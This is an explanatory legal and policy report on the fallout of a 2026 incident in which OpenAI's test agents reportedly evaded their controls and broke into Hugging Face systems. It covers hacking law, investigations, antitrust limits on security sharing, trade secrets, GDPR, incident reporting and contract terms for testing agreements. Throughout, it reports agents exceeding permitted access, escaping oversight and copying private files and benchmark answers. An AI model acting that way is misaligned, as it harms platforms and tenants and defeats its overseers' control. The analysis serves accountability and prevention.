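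California law may be more promising. The state's hacking law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" someone or something else to access it. Since January 2026, another California law has prevented a company from defending a civil claim by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but a claimant under the hacking law still has to prove that the company acted knowingly.

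Tenants could have their own claims, because California's hacking law lets owners of data, as well as owners of computers, sue for losses. A benchmark's developers might try to recover the cost of finding out which answers the agents had copied. The cost of writing new problems would be harder to recover under the CFAA, because the Supreme Court reads the statute's definition of loss as focusing on technological harm, and a leak of answers doesn't change the files.

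A negligence claim would not require proof of intent. The claimant would argue that OpenAI owed others reasonable care when testing dangerous models, failed to take it and caused foreseeable harm. The warnings in May and June would be strong evidence that OpenAI was careless. Recovering damages would be difficult, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses between companies that have no special relationship. Hugging Face could argue that the agents also interfered with its property.

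Contract claims depend on who agreed to what. OpenAI publishes models on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could argue that the intrusion broke the terms of OpenAI's account. OpenAI might reply that the agents were not using that account. A tenant probably has no contract with OpenAI about its private files, so it would have to rely on its contract with Hugging Face. Online services commonly limit what customers can recover from them.

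### Investigations and lawsuits so far

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement in July, but prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. They can decline despite a victim's report or proceed even if the victim loses interest. Mills found that nobody had filed criminal charges by 13 October.

Most of the investigations that have become public are by states. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight broke consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports a similar demand from California's attorney general after a series of incidents. Delaware's Department of Justice then opened its own investigation, a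 year after it approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Consumer protection law appeals to these offices because it can apply to careless or misleading business practices without proof that anyone meant to hack.

Senator Hawley opened an inquiry in September, Axios reported. According to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026), he sent OpenAI 16 questions and said the company was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. A senator can put evidence on the public record but cannot convict or fine a company.

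Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that OpenAI's agents never attacked, filed the main lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from knowingly accessing computers without permission, and is not asking for damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

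LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's hacking law, but it is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, so it must show that it was itself injured. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association whose staff had worked against an insurer's policy. LASST therefore has a real chance of being heard, but it must also show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The order it requests would have the same weakness, because OpenAI could say it did not know about the next intrusion either.

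Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said his group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was doing nothing, for what he called "structural reasons". Hugging Face has commercial reasons for restraint, since both it and its prospective owner, Nvidia, have dealings with OpenAI.

Delangue's published requests for traces and computing power are not a legal promise not to sue, so Hugging Face or a future owner could still bring a claim before the time limit expires. TechSpot contrasts the requests with asking for damages, and some reports summed them up as a decision not to sue. No settlement between the two companies is publicly known.

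### What a safe harbour can promise

In a safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. In a well-written one, the company also states that it authorises the research. That statement is more useful than the promise, because access is not unauthorised if the right company has permitted it.

Researchers who test AI models have particular reason to want such promises, because a company may describe unusual prompts as hacking. In a 2024 court filing, OpenAI accused the New York Times of paying someone to hack its products. The alleged hacking consisted of prompting ChatGPT until it reproduced the newspaper's articles. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, make limited exceptions to their terms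 of service and support a researcher if someone else takes action against them. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

| Who might act against the researcher | Does the company's safe harbour bind them? |
|---|---|
| The company that made the promise | Yes, if the researcher kept to its conditions |
| Its cloud supplier or another platform | No, unless they have made a promise too |
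| A tenant whose files the researcher opened | No |
| Federal or state prosecutors | No, though the company's permission is strong evidence that the access was lawful |
| Foreign authorities | No, and their law may define permission differently |

If Hugging Face had offered a broad safe harbour in July, it would not have covered the Modal customer's application or the four accounts on outside services. A lab that sends an AI agent to test a hub should therefore check whether each company whose systems the agent could reach permits the test. It should also keep a dated copy of any safe harbour it relies on, because a company can change its rules for later tests.

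## What may competitors lawfully tell each other about security?

Competitors may generally tell each other about flaws, stolen credentials and methods of attack, as long as they leave out prices, release dates and other business plans. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly protects much of this sharing, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. A company must also respect other people's rights in the evidence it shares. For example, a platform cannot hand over a tenant's trade secrets or personal data merely because an investigator would find them useful.

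### Why a flaw differs from a price

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, bars rivals from agreeing not to compete. American courts condemn price-fixing between competitors without asking whether it did harm. They usually judge exchanges of information under the more lenient "rule of reason", comparing the state of competition with and without the exchange.

If two labs know each other's next price or release date, both can charge more or delay releases without fear of losing customers. Learning that an intruder has stolen a password doesn't help them do either. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (April 2014) describes threat information as typically very technical and unlikely to help companies raise prices or reduce innovation. But it warns companies not to use security sharing as a cover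 for fixing prices or dividing up a market.

The statement relies on a letter that the Justice Department sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research body for the energy industry. The institute wanted energy companies to exchange good practice and information about vulnerabilities, and perhaps eventually data about attacks in progress. The department did not object, partly because the participants would not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. AI labs would find it hard to avoid discussing future product innovation, because a security finding about an unreleased model can reveal what the model can do.

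Applied to AI labs, the agencies' reasoning gives roughly these results:

| What a lab might tell a rival | Competition risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen credential or the address of an intruder's server | Very low | The rival can block an attack but learns nothing about the lab's plans |
| A flaw in software that both companies use | Low | Both can repair it and go on competing, though agreeing to boycott the software's maker could be illegal |
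| A dangerous ability of an unreleased model | Moderate | The rival can prepare safeguards but also learns how far the lab's research has got |
| The model's release date, price or planned computing capacity | High | The rival can adjust its own plans |

A lab and a hosting platform are often supplier and customer, and the law treats their exchanges more leniently than those between competitors. But a platform deals with many labs and could pass one lab's plans to another. Competitors can break the law by coordinating through a shared business partner. In 2015, a US appeals court ruled that book publishers had done this through Apple over e-book prices. A platform that warns several labs about the same flaw should therefore not tell them when the others plan to release their next models.

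The 2014 statement drew on general guidelines for collaboration between competitors, which the agencies withdrew in December 2024. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace those guidelines, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The withdrawal did not change the law that courts apply, but it left company lawyers with less guidance to rely on when engineers want a quick answer.

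### What EU guidance adds

EU competition law similarly distinguishes technical information from commercially sensitive information. HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023) explains that the European Commission's current guidelines, which took effect on 21 July 2023, include a rewritten chapter on information exchange. Some exchanges, such as those about future prices, can break the law without proof that they affected the market. In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that this can apply even if the companies made no other agreement.

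A company can also risk breaching competition law by receiving information it did not request. The Commission generally assumes that a company has accepted commercially sensitive information a rival sends by email or chat unless the company publicly distances itself or reports the disclosure to the authorities, according to Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*. Suppose a lab sends a list of stolen tokens to a hub that also develops models, and the message includes the launch date of the lab's next model. The hub can act on the tokens, but it should object in writing to the disclosure of the date and keep it from its product managers.

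The guidelines recommend clean teams, groups of named people who may see a competitor's confidential data and are kept away from competing work. Companies commonly use them while negotiating a merger, but Bird & Bird's *Information exchange* points out that the Commission now suggests them, or an independent trustee, for any kind of cooperation. A clean team would suit an investigation where the same trace contains both useful evidence and business plans.

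### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 turned the American agencies' policy on threat information into law. It lets private companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. Cyber threat indicators include vulnerabilities, methods of getting past a security control and descriptions of the data an intruder took. Defensive measures are tools or techniques that detect or stop a threat.

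Companies that follow the Act's rules do not violate federal antitrust law by exchanging this information or helping each other investigate a threat. Nobody can successfully sue them merely for sharing or receiving it. The Act also protects companies that monitor their own systems for threats and limits how regulators can use what companies send to the government.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Recipients must obey lawful restrictions the sender places on further use. The Act also leaves contracts and trade-secret rights intact, so it does not release a platform from a promise of confidentiality to a tenant.

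The Act was in force during the July intrusion and would have covered the most useful exchanges between OpenAI and Hugging Face:

| Evidence from July | Does the Act protect sharing it? |
|---|---|
| The matching credentials, the storage account and the server name | Yes, as threat indicators |
| The flaws in Artifactory that OpenAI reported to JFrog | Yes |
| A description of the files that agents took | Yes, but this does not extend to giving away the files themselves |
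| Full agent traces | Only the parts that describe the threat; details of how OpenAI trains its models would probably fall outside |

The Act's future is uncertain. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November until the end of January 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that a law signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026, retroactive to the original expiry date. The Act now runs until 11 December under a temporary spending bill, which DiMolfetta described in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

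Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reports that on 8 December the House introduced another temporary spending bill that would extend the Act again. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

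If the Act lapses, companies can still exchange indicators, but without its protection from lawsuits, as Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* noted after the 2025 expiry. Congress later restored the protection retroactively, but a company's lawyers could not have counted on that at the time. An expiry date could make them hesitate during an incident, when speed matters.

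### The proposal to exempt AI labs

The 2015 Act is about threats to computer systems, so it does not clearly cover a warning that a new model deceives its developers or could help someone make a biological weapon. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the intrusion, members of both parties introduced a bill to fill this gap. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

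1. Companies could exchange information or help each other in good faith to deal with a listed AI security risk. The list includes AI that substantially reduces its developer's ability to control it, AI that helps someone make weapons, and theft of a model by China or another designated country.
2. Companies could agree to delay or limit a model's development or release to reduce such a risk. They would first have to give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

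In court, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its action served another purpose. Companies that receive information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The exemption for sharing would not cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the overall risk, even if the companies meant well.

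For an intrusion like July's, the bill would help most with agent traces. OpenAI could have shown other labs how its agents evaded its control without asking whether each passage counted as a threat indicator. Hosting platforms could also use the exemption, because the bill is not limited to AI labs. But the bill would do little for a hub worried about ordinary theft. If an American competitor stole a tenant's model, the theft would count as a listed risk only if it created a substantial danger of something worse, such as a weapon or a loss of control. The companies could still exchange evidence of the theft under the 2015 Act.

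Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* supports the bill because engineers need to warn their counterparts quickly, while a formal opinion from the Justice Department or the FTC often takes months. Agency guidance would help, but private plaintiffs and states could still sue. People who helped develop the proposal wrote the article, and much of its evidence comes from labs and their employees, who have an interest in blaming the law for limited cooperation. The article acknowledges that commercial and personal rivalries may also be responsible. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face exchanged credentials and a server name within a day, so existing law did not prevent the simplest kind of sharing. But they were not direct rivals like OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither was asking for the other's research.

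The second exemption is much more controversial. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. In September, a lawsuit centred on subscribers' interests claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Companies can all keep selling their products while sharing information about security flaws, but an agreement to slow development limits what customers can buy.

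Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome agency guidance. One expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous. The Chamber had asked its experts about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI abilities, so their answers are weak evidence against the information-sharing half of the bill, which Congress could pass alone.

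### Standing groups and handling labels

Some labs already share security information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 it announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in advanced models, threats such as unauthorised access, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The member companies that signed were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing information about abilities is the most delicate under competition law, because it may also reveal a lab's progress to its rivals.

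Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that its members had discussed how to identify distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities), but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. This example supports Just Security's argument better than the events of July do, because it involves direct competitors and a defence that may require them to act together.

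Three of the Forum's members run large cloud platforms, but Hugging Face is not a member, and Just Security notes that no start-ups or smaller companies belong to it. The Forum could therefore warn the largest labs and cloud providers without reaching the public hub that most needed the warning. In July, Hugging Face depended on direct contact with OpenAI.

A wider group may be better able to include platforms. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, which collects warnings from its members and passes them on. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Under the plan, the centre would share information about threats across critical infrastructure, such as power and transport, so whether a model hub could join would depend on the membership rules.

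Security teams commonly label what they share using the Traffic Light Protocol, an international convention:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals in the exchange |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
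| Clear | Anyone |

The choice between the two amber labels could determine whether tenants hear about an intrusion. If a lab gives a hub a list of affected accounts and marks the list Amber, the hub can warn the accounts' owners, but if the list is marked Amber+Strict, the hub needs the lab's permission first. A label is only a request unless a contract or law makes it binding, although the 2015 Act requires recipients of threat indicators to respect a sender's lawful restrictions.

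### When the evidence contains a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it has value because others do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. An EU directive from the same year has a similar test. An unreleased model in a private repository should qualify if its owner limits who can open it and the platform has agreed to keep it confidential.

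Reasonable protection does not have to be perfect. In 1970 an American appeals court sided with the chemical company DuPont after photographers flew over its half-built methanol plant in Texas. The court did not expect DuPont to put a roof over a building site. By the same reasoning, a tenant should not lose legal protection for its secret because an AI agent found a flaw nobody knew about. A tenant that left its own access token in a public dataset would have a weaker claim.

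If a platform shows a tenant's secret to a tester, the tenant's rights depend on what the tester has agreed to and does next:

| What happens | Is the information still secret? | Whom might the tenant sue? |
|---|---|---|
| The tester has promised confidentiality and tells nobody | Yes | The platform, if its contract did not allow the disclosure |
| The tester has made no such promise | Probably, though the tenant may have to argue the point | The platform; also the tester, if it uses information it should have known was confidential |
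| The tester tells a lab's model developers | Yes, while few people know it | The platform, the tester and the lab, if the lab knew or should have known where the information came from |
| Somebody publishes it | Perhaps not | Whoever published it, but often not people who later learned it innocently |

In 2004 a California appeals court said that information posted online could still count as a secret if the posting was so obscure or brief that the relevant people never learned of it. The ruling could help the owner of the private rows that an OpenAI agent copied into a public dataset in July, depending on how long the rows stayed public and who downloaded them.

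OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had copied private files. But under American law, a company can still be liable if it uses a secret after learning that someone obtained it improperly. By 20 July at the latest, OpenAI had reason to keep the copied benchmark answers and Hugging Face's source code away from its researchers. A tenant that finds its files in a lab's records should therefore notify the lab in writing, which makes it much harder for the lab to claim later that it didn't know.

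Benchmark answers are a less certain case because the owner has to show that keeping them secret has economic value. A company that sells evaluations can point to its income. University researchers may have to argue that labs would pay for a reliable test or that a competitor could profit from the answers.

Trade-secret law offers little protection against residual knowledge, which is what people remember after their access to confidential information ends. A court can forbid someone to use a particular secret, but the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does not let it keep a person out of a new job merely because of what they know. A rival may also lawfully discover the same method independently.

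### When logs contain personal data

The user names, email addresses and internet addresses in a hub's logs are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when they relate to an identifiable person. The GDPR applies to Hugging Face's work in Europe, where the company has an office in Paris, and can also apply to American labs that serve people in the EU.

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. A hub is usually the controller of its own security logs but a processor of the customer records in a tenant's private dataset. The hub can decide to share relevant log entries, as long as it has a legal basis. It needs the tenant's authorisation before letting an outside tester handle the dataset, though the tenant may have given this in general terms when signing up.

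The lab's role depends on why it uses the data. A lab that tests the hub's defences on the hub's instructions is also a processor. If it studies the logs to find out why its own model misbehaved, it becomes a controller because the purpose is its own, and it then has its own duties to the people whose data is in the logs.

Under the GDPR, companies can usually investigate an intrusion without the consent of each person whose data is involved. They can rely on a legitimate interest if people's rights do not outweigh it, and the regulation's preamble recognises network security as such an interest. They must still share no more data than they need. For example, to confirm that both companies are seeing the same intruder, Hugging Face might send OpenAI a server name and three log entries instead of all 17,000 events.

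Replacing user names with codes also helps, though the coded data may still count as personal. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the answer can depend on whether the recipient can realistically identify the people. A hashed email address can therefore be personal data for a lab that can test it against a list of likely addresses.

Sending personal data from the EU to the United States requires a further safeguard. The recipient can join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025, or sign the Commission's standard contract terms. Letting an engineer in California read logs stored in Paris also counts as a transfer.

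After a personal data breach, a controller must tell its data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. If the agents reached personal data in a tenant's private dataset in July, Hugging Face would therefore have had to warn the tenant, and the tenant would have decided whether to notify an authority. The duty would not cover a dataset that contained only code and test answers, however valuable it was.

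American breach laws are narrower. California's covers specified combinations of data, such as a name with a Social Security number or an email address with its password. Since January 2026, companies have generally had 30 days to tell affected residents. A company holding such data for someone else must notify the data's owner immediately after discovering the breach.

### Who has to report an intrusion

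Several newer laws require companies to report dangerous AI incidents or attacks on important services. The laws differ on which companies must report, so an intrusion that starts at a lab and harms a platform could lead to several reports or none.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Would it apply to an intrusion like July's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Doubtful if nobody is hurt |
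| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Doubtful, for similar reasons |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the code | Probably, for a released model |
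| EU NIS2 directive | Cloud companies and other important services | The national authority or incident response team | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | Probably, if the platform counts as a cloud service |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | The national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw | Yes, for the maker of the exploited software |

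California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by physical injury or catastrophic harm, neither of which happened in July. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so its agents' escape might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that copying benchmark answers did not reveal a catastrophic risk. Under this definition, a lab could break into another company without having to report it.

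A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor might find an incident that a lab had wrongly decided not to report, though perhaps months after the platform needed to know.

The EU's AI Act has a different weakness, which is that it largely excludes research on models before they reach the market, such as the prototype involved in July. A duty to report is more likely in this case because GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, was also involved. If OpenAI had run the same test with the prototype alone, it could have argued more strongly that the Act did not apply.

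The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty was not yet in force in July, when OpenAI's agents exploited JFrog's Artifactory. If the same attack happened now, JFrog would have to send its first warning within 24 hours of learning about it, probably before a fix was ready. For security reasons, the authorities can delay passing the details to other countries' response teams.

Governments can keep most of these reports confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports with other parts of government. New York's public-records law exempts trade secrets, and the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential business information. This confidentiality makes labs more willing to report candidly, but it also means a platform cannot count on governments to tell it what a lab has reported.

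None of the three American AI laws gives the damaged platform a general right to be informed by the lab. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a platform could itself alert the state. But on 16 July Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, so it could have reported only an attack by an unidentified AI agent.

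## What should an agreement between a lab and a platform say?

An agreement for a security test should prevent the lab from accessing other tenants' files, forbid it to train on anything it sees, and let an independent party verify both. A platform's ordinary customer terms do none of this, and a non-disclosure agreement does only part of it. Even a good contract mainly supplements technical barriers, because compensation after a leak doesn't erase what a rival has learned.

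### Six forms of agreement

| Form | What it settles | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Customer terms | Payment, acceptable use and the platform's duties to the tenant | Tests by outsiders, and often the tenant's right to know who opened its files |
| Non-disclosure agreement | What the recipient must keep secret and how it may use it | Permission to enter systems, and safe ways of testing them |
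| Penetration-testing agreement | Authorisation, scope, dates and the reporting of flaws | Often competitive use, since a security firm rarely competes with its client's customers |
| Data-processing agreement | How a company handles personal data for a customer | Weights, source code and benchmark answers that contain no personal data |
| Incident-response agreement signed in advance | Emergency contacts, and the evidence each side will preserve and share | Companies that have not signed, such as the Modal customer in July |
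| Group agreement | Common rules for warnings among many companies | Permission to test a particular system, and companies outside the group |

A lab that tests a hub would normally need a penetration-testing agreement and a non-disclosure agreement, plus a data-processing agreement if its testers could reach personal data. Even all three together can leave a tenant's most valuable property, its model weights, unprotected. The *Data Processing Agreement* of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, covers only personal data that customers upload, and defines a security incident as something that compromises this data. The theft of a model's weights would usually not be covered or count as a security incident.

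Where it applies, Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* requires the lab to handle personal data only on the customer's documented instructions, and everyone the lab authorises to handle that data must keep it confidential. A testing agreement could extend the same terms to weights, code and benchmark answers.

Group agreements work better for sharing warnings than for authorising security tests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three labs were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. Sharing helps because each lab sees only the attempts on its own models, but it does not authorise anyone to enter another company's systems.

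### What Hugging Face promises its tenants

In its *Terms of Service* (2022), Hugging Face promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to keep private repositories confidential. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded no change to them up to 21 October 2026. The terms also have a stricter confidentiality section, but it covers only information about the terms themselves and the negotiations before signing, so it probably doesn't protect a tenant's unreleased model. GitHub avoids this gap in its corporate terms by treating material that a customer stores only in private repositories as confidential information.

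Hugging Face's privacy policy also lets it open private content without the tenant's consent for reasons such as security or a legal duty. ConductAtlas' *Access to Private Content Without Consent* points out that this clause gives users neither notice nor a right to audit. Hugging Face may use contractors to perform its obligations, so it could probably rely on these terms to let a security firm in. Admitting a rival lab that also wanted to measure its own agents would be harder to justify, because the measurement would serve the lab.

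Given the planned sale of Hugging Face to Nvidia, a tenant that competes with Nvidia should also ask for a written promise that the contents of its private repositories will not reach Nvidia's product teams. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Privacy Policy*, Hugging Face may share user and personal information with businesses that join its corporate group through a sale.

If something goes wrong, the standard terms strongly favour the platform:

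- **Compensation.** Hugging Face owes at most what the tenant paid in the previous 12 months, or $50 for a free service. A company that paid $6,000 could therefore recover at most $6,000 for a stolen model, and could not claim lost profits. The cap does not apply to fraud, gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate misconduct.
- **Stolen credentials.** The tenant must cover Hugging Face's costs if someone else uses the tenant's credentials, unless Hugging Face's own serious misconduct directly caused the problem.
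- **Time limit.** ConductAtlas reads the terms as requiring any claim within a year of the event, so a tenant with a complaint about July 2026 may have to act by July 2027.
- **Deletion.** After a tenant closes its account, Hugging Face makes commercially reasonable efforts to delete the tenant's repositories within 90 days, but does not delete copies that it or other users have made.

Large customers can negotiate other terms. Hugging Face offers data-processing agreements through an enterprise plan (*Security*), but a lab worried about its model weights would need to ask for more.

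### What labs forbid their customers to do

Labs protect themselves much better. *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* reports that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its service to build competing products or train competing models, and from reverse engineering or duplicating the service. OpenAI has long banned the use of its models' output to develop competing models.

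These bans apply only to the customer. They stop a hub that uses Claude to examine its own code from training a rival model on the answers, but they don't stop a lab that tests the hub from using what it learns to build a competing hosting service. A testing agreement therefore needs to ban the lab from doing so.

The line between testing a rival's product and competing with it can also be unclear. On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had found OpenAI's engineers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to test GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI described its use of Claude as industry-standard benchmarking and safety work. Both descriptions could be true, since comparing a model with a rival's can both reveal a danger and show engineers what to improve. A contract should state which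 comparisons it permits and who may see the results.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI used Anthropic's public API, and both labs relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. They published their results on 27 August.

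This exchange was fairly low-risk because neither lab needed the other's weights or access to its internal systems, and no tenant's files were involved. Still, each lab learned something about a competitor. OpenAI found, for example, that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts. OpenAI also included extracts from Opus 4's reasoning in its report, so the arrangement evidently allowed testers to publish some of what they saw.

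Little is publicly known about the terms. The companies have not explained how long each could keep the other's prompts and answers, which employees could see them, or whether either lab could ask for cuts before publication. It is also unclear whether they had a special contract or relied on exceptions to their ordinary terms.

Techzine (2025) reports that both labs said Anthropic's withdrawal of access was unrelated to the exchange. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* adds that the withdrawal affected a different OpenAI team, and that Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. A contract that names safety testers separately would make it easier to end another team's access without stopping the testers' work.

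The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the labs came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes a legally binding agreement that the companies discussed with their lawyers. Each lab would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Under its current rules, Anthropic could keep that promise for its strongest models only with an exemption from the usual 30-day data retention.

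*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed. The collapse suggests that labs and platforms should negotiate before they urgently need a test. Ehsan goes too far in seeing a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape, because the same companies had completed a voluntary exchange a year earlier. Cooperation also continued in another form, and in September *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on steps to address safety problems.

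### Fifteen clauses and how to notice a breach

A clause is much more useful if someone can tell when a company has broken it, so the table lists the most likely sign of a breach for each clause, along with the failure the clause addresses.

| Clause | Failure it addresses | How someone would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The lab uses a security test to study its rivals | Searches in the logs that have nothing to do with the agreed question |
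| Scope | A tester or agent enters the wrong system | Network records show connections outside the permitted list |
| Customers' consent or exclusion | The platform gives away access that a tenant never approved | Someone opens a tenant's file, or a decoy file that sets off an alarm |
| Named people and clean team | The lab's model developers see confidential data | Logins by people who are not on the list |
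| Training and competitive use | A rival's data ends up in a model or product | Training records, or a model that can reproduce a hidden marker |
| Residual knowledge | A tester takes a rival's method to the next project | Staff transfers and dated research notes, though a breach may leave no trace |
| Retention and deletion | Copies remain after the test | A reviewer finds markers in the lab's storage or backups |
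| Ownership of findings | The lab sells a flaw or keeps it to itself | The reviewer finds a flaw in the test records that is missing from the report |
| Notice periods | The platform or tenant learns too late to react | The logs show a long gap between the event and the warning |
| Publication and redaction | A company publishes a tenant's secret or hides its own mistakes | The reviewer compares the public report with the private one |
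| Reports to authorities | A company uses confidentiality to silence a victim | The victim or an employee complains of pressure |
| Audit | Nobody checks the other promises | A company refuses or delays an inspection |
| Liability | The victim pays for someone else's mistake | The responsible company rejects a valid claim |
| Insurance | The responsible company cannot pay | The insurer reports that the policy has lapsed |
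| Termination | Access continues after the test ends | An old account or token still works |

### Who may see what

A useful purpose clause states a specific question, such as whether one tenant can read another's files through the dataset processor. A broad purpose like "improving security" could justify looking at almost anything. A narrow purpose also helps the companies show that they discussed a flaw and not their business plans, which competition law treats very differently. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers suing several labs over an alleged slowdown pact built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Companies that cooperate should therefore expect their explanations to be used as evidence.

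If the test uses only artificial data, the platform does not need every tenant's consent, though it should tell tenants which lab is testing. If testers might reach a tenant's real files, that tenant should have to agree in advance. Giving the lab a list of competitors whose files are off limits would show it which rivals keep private material on the platform. Excluding all real tenants avoids this risk.

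The clean team should consist of named people who do not develop models, set prices or sell products. Each member signs a personal confidentiality agreement and keeps their work in separate storage. A lawyer or another reviewer checks anything members want to tell colleagues outside the team. For example, the lab's product managers might learn that the test has finished but not what it found.

AI labs have two particular difficulties with clean teams. The people best qualified to test a platform with an AI agent may be the same people who improve the agent, so the lab has to take them off that work for a while. Many companies also use AI assistants that search all their internal documents. Unless the lab blocks the assistant from the clean team's storage, anyone in the company could ask it what the team found.

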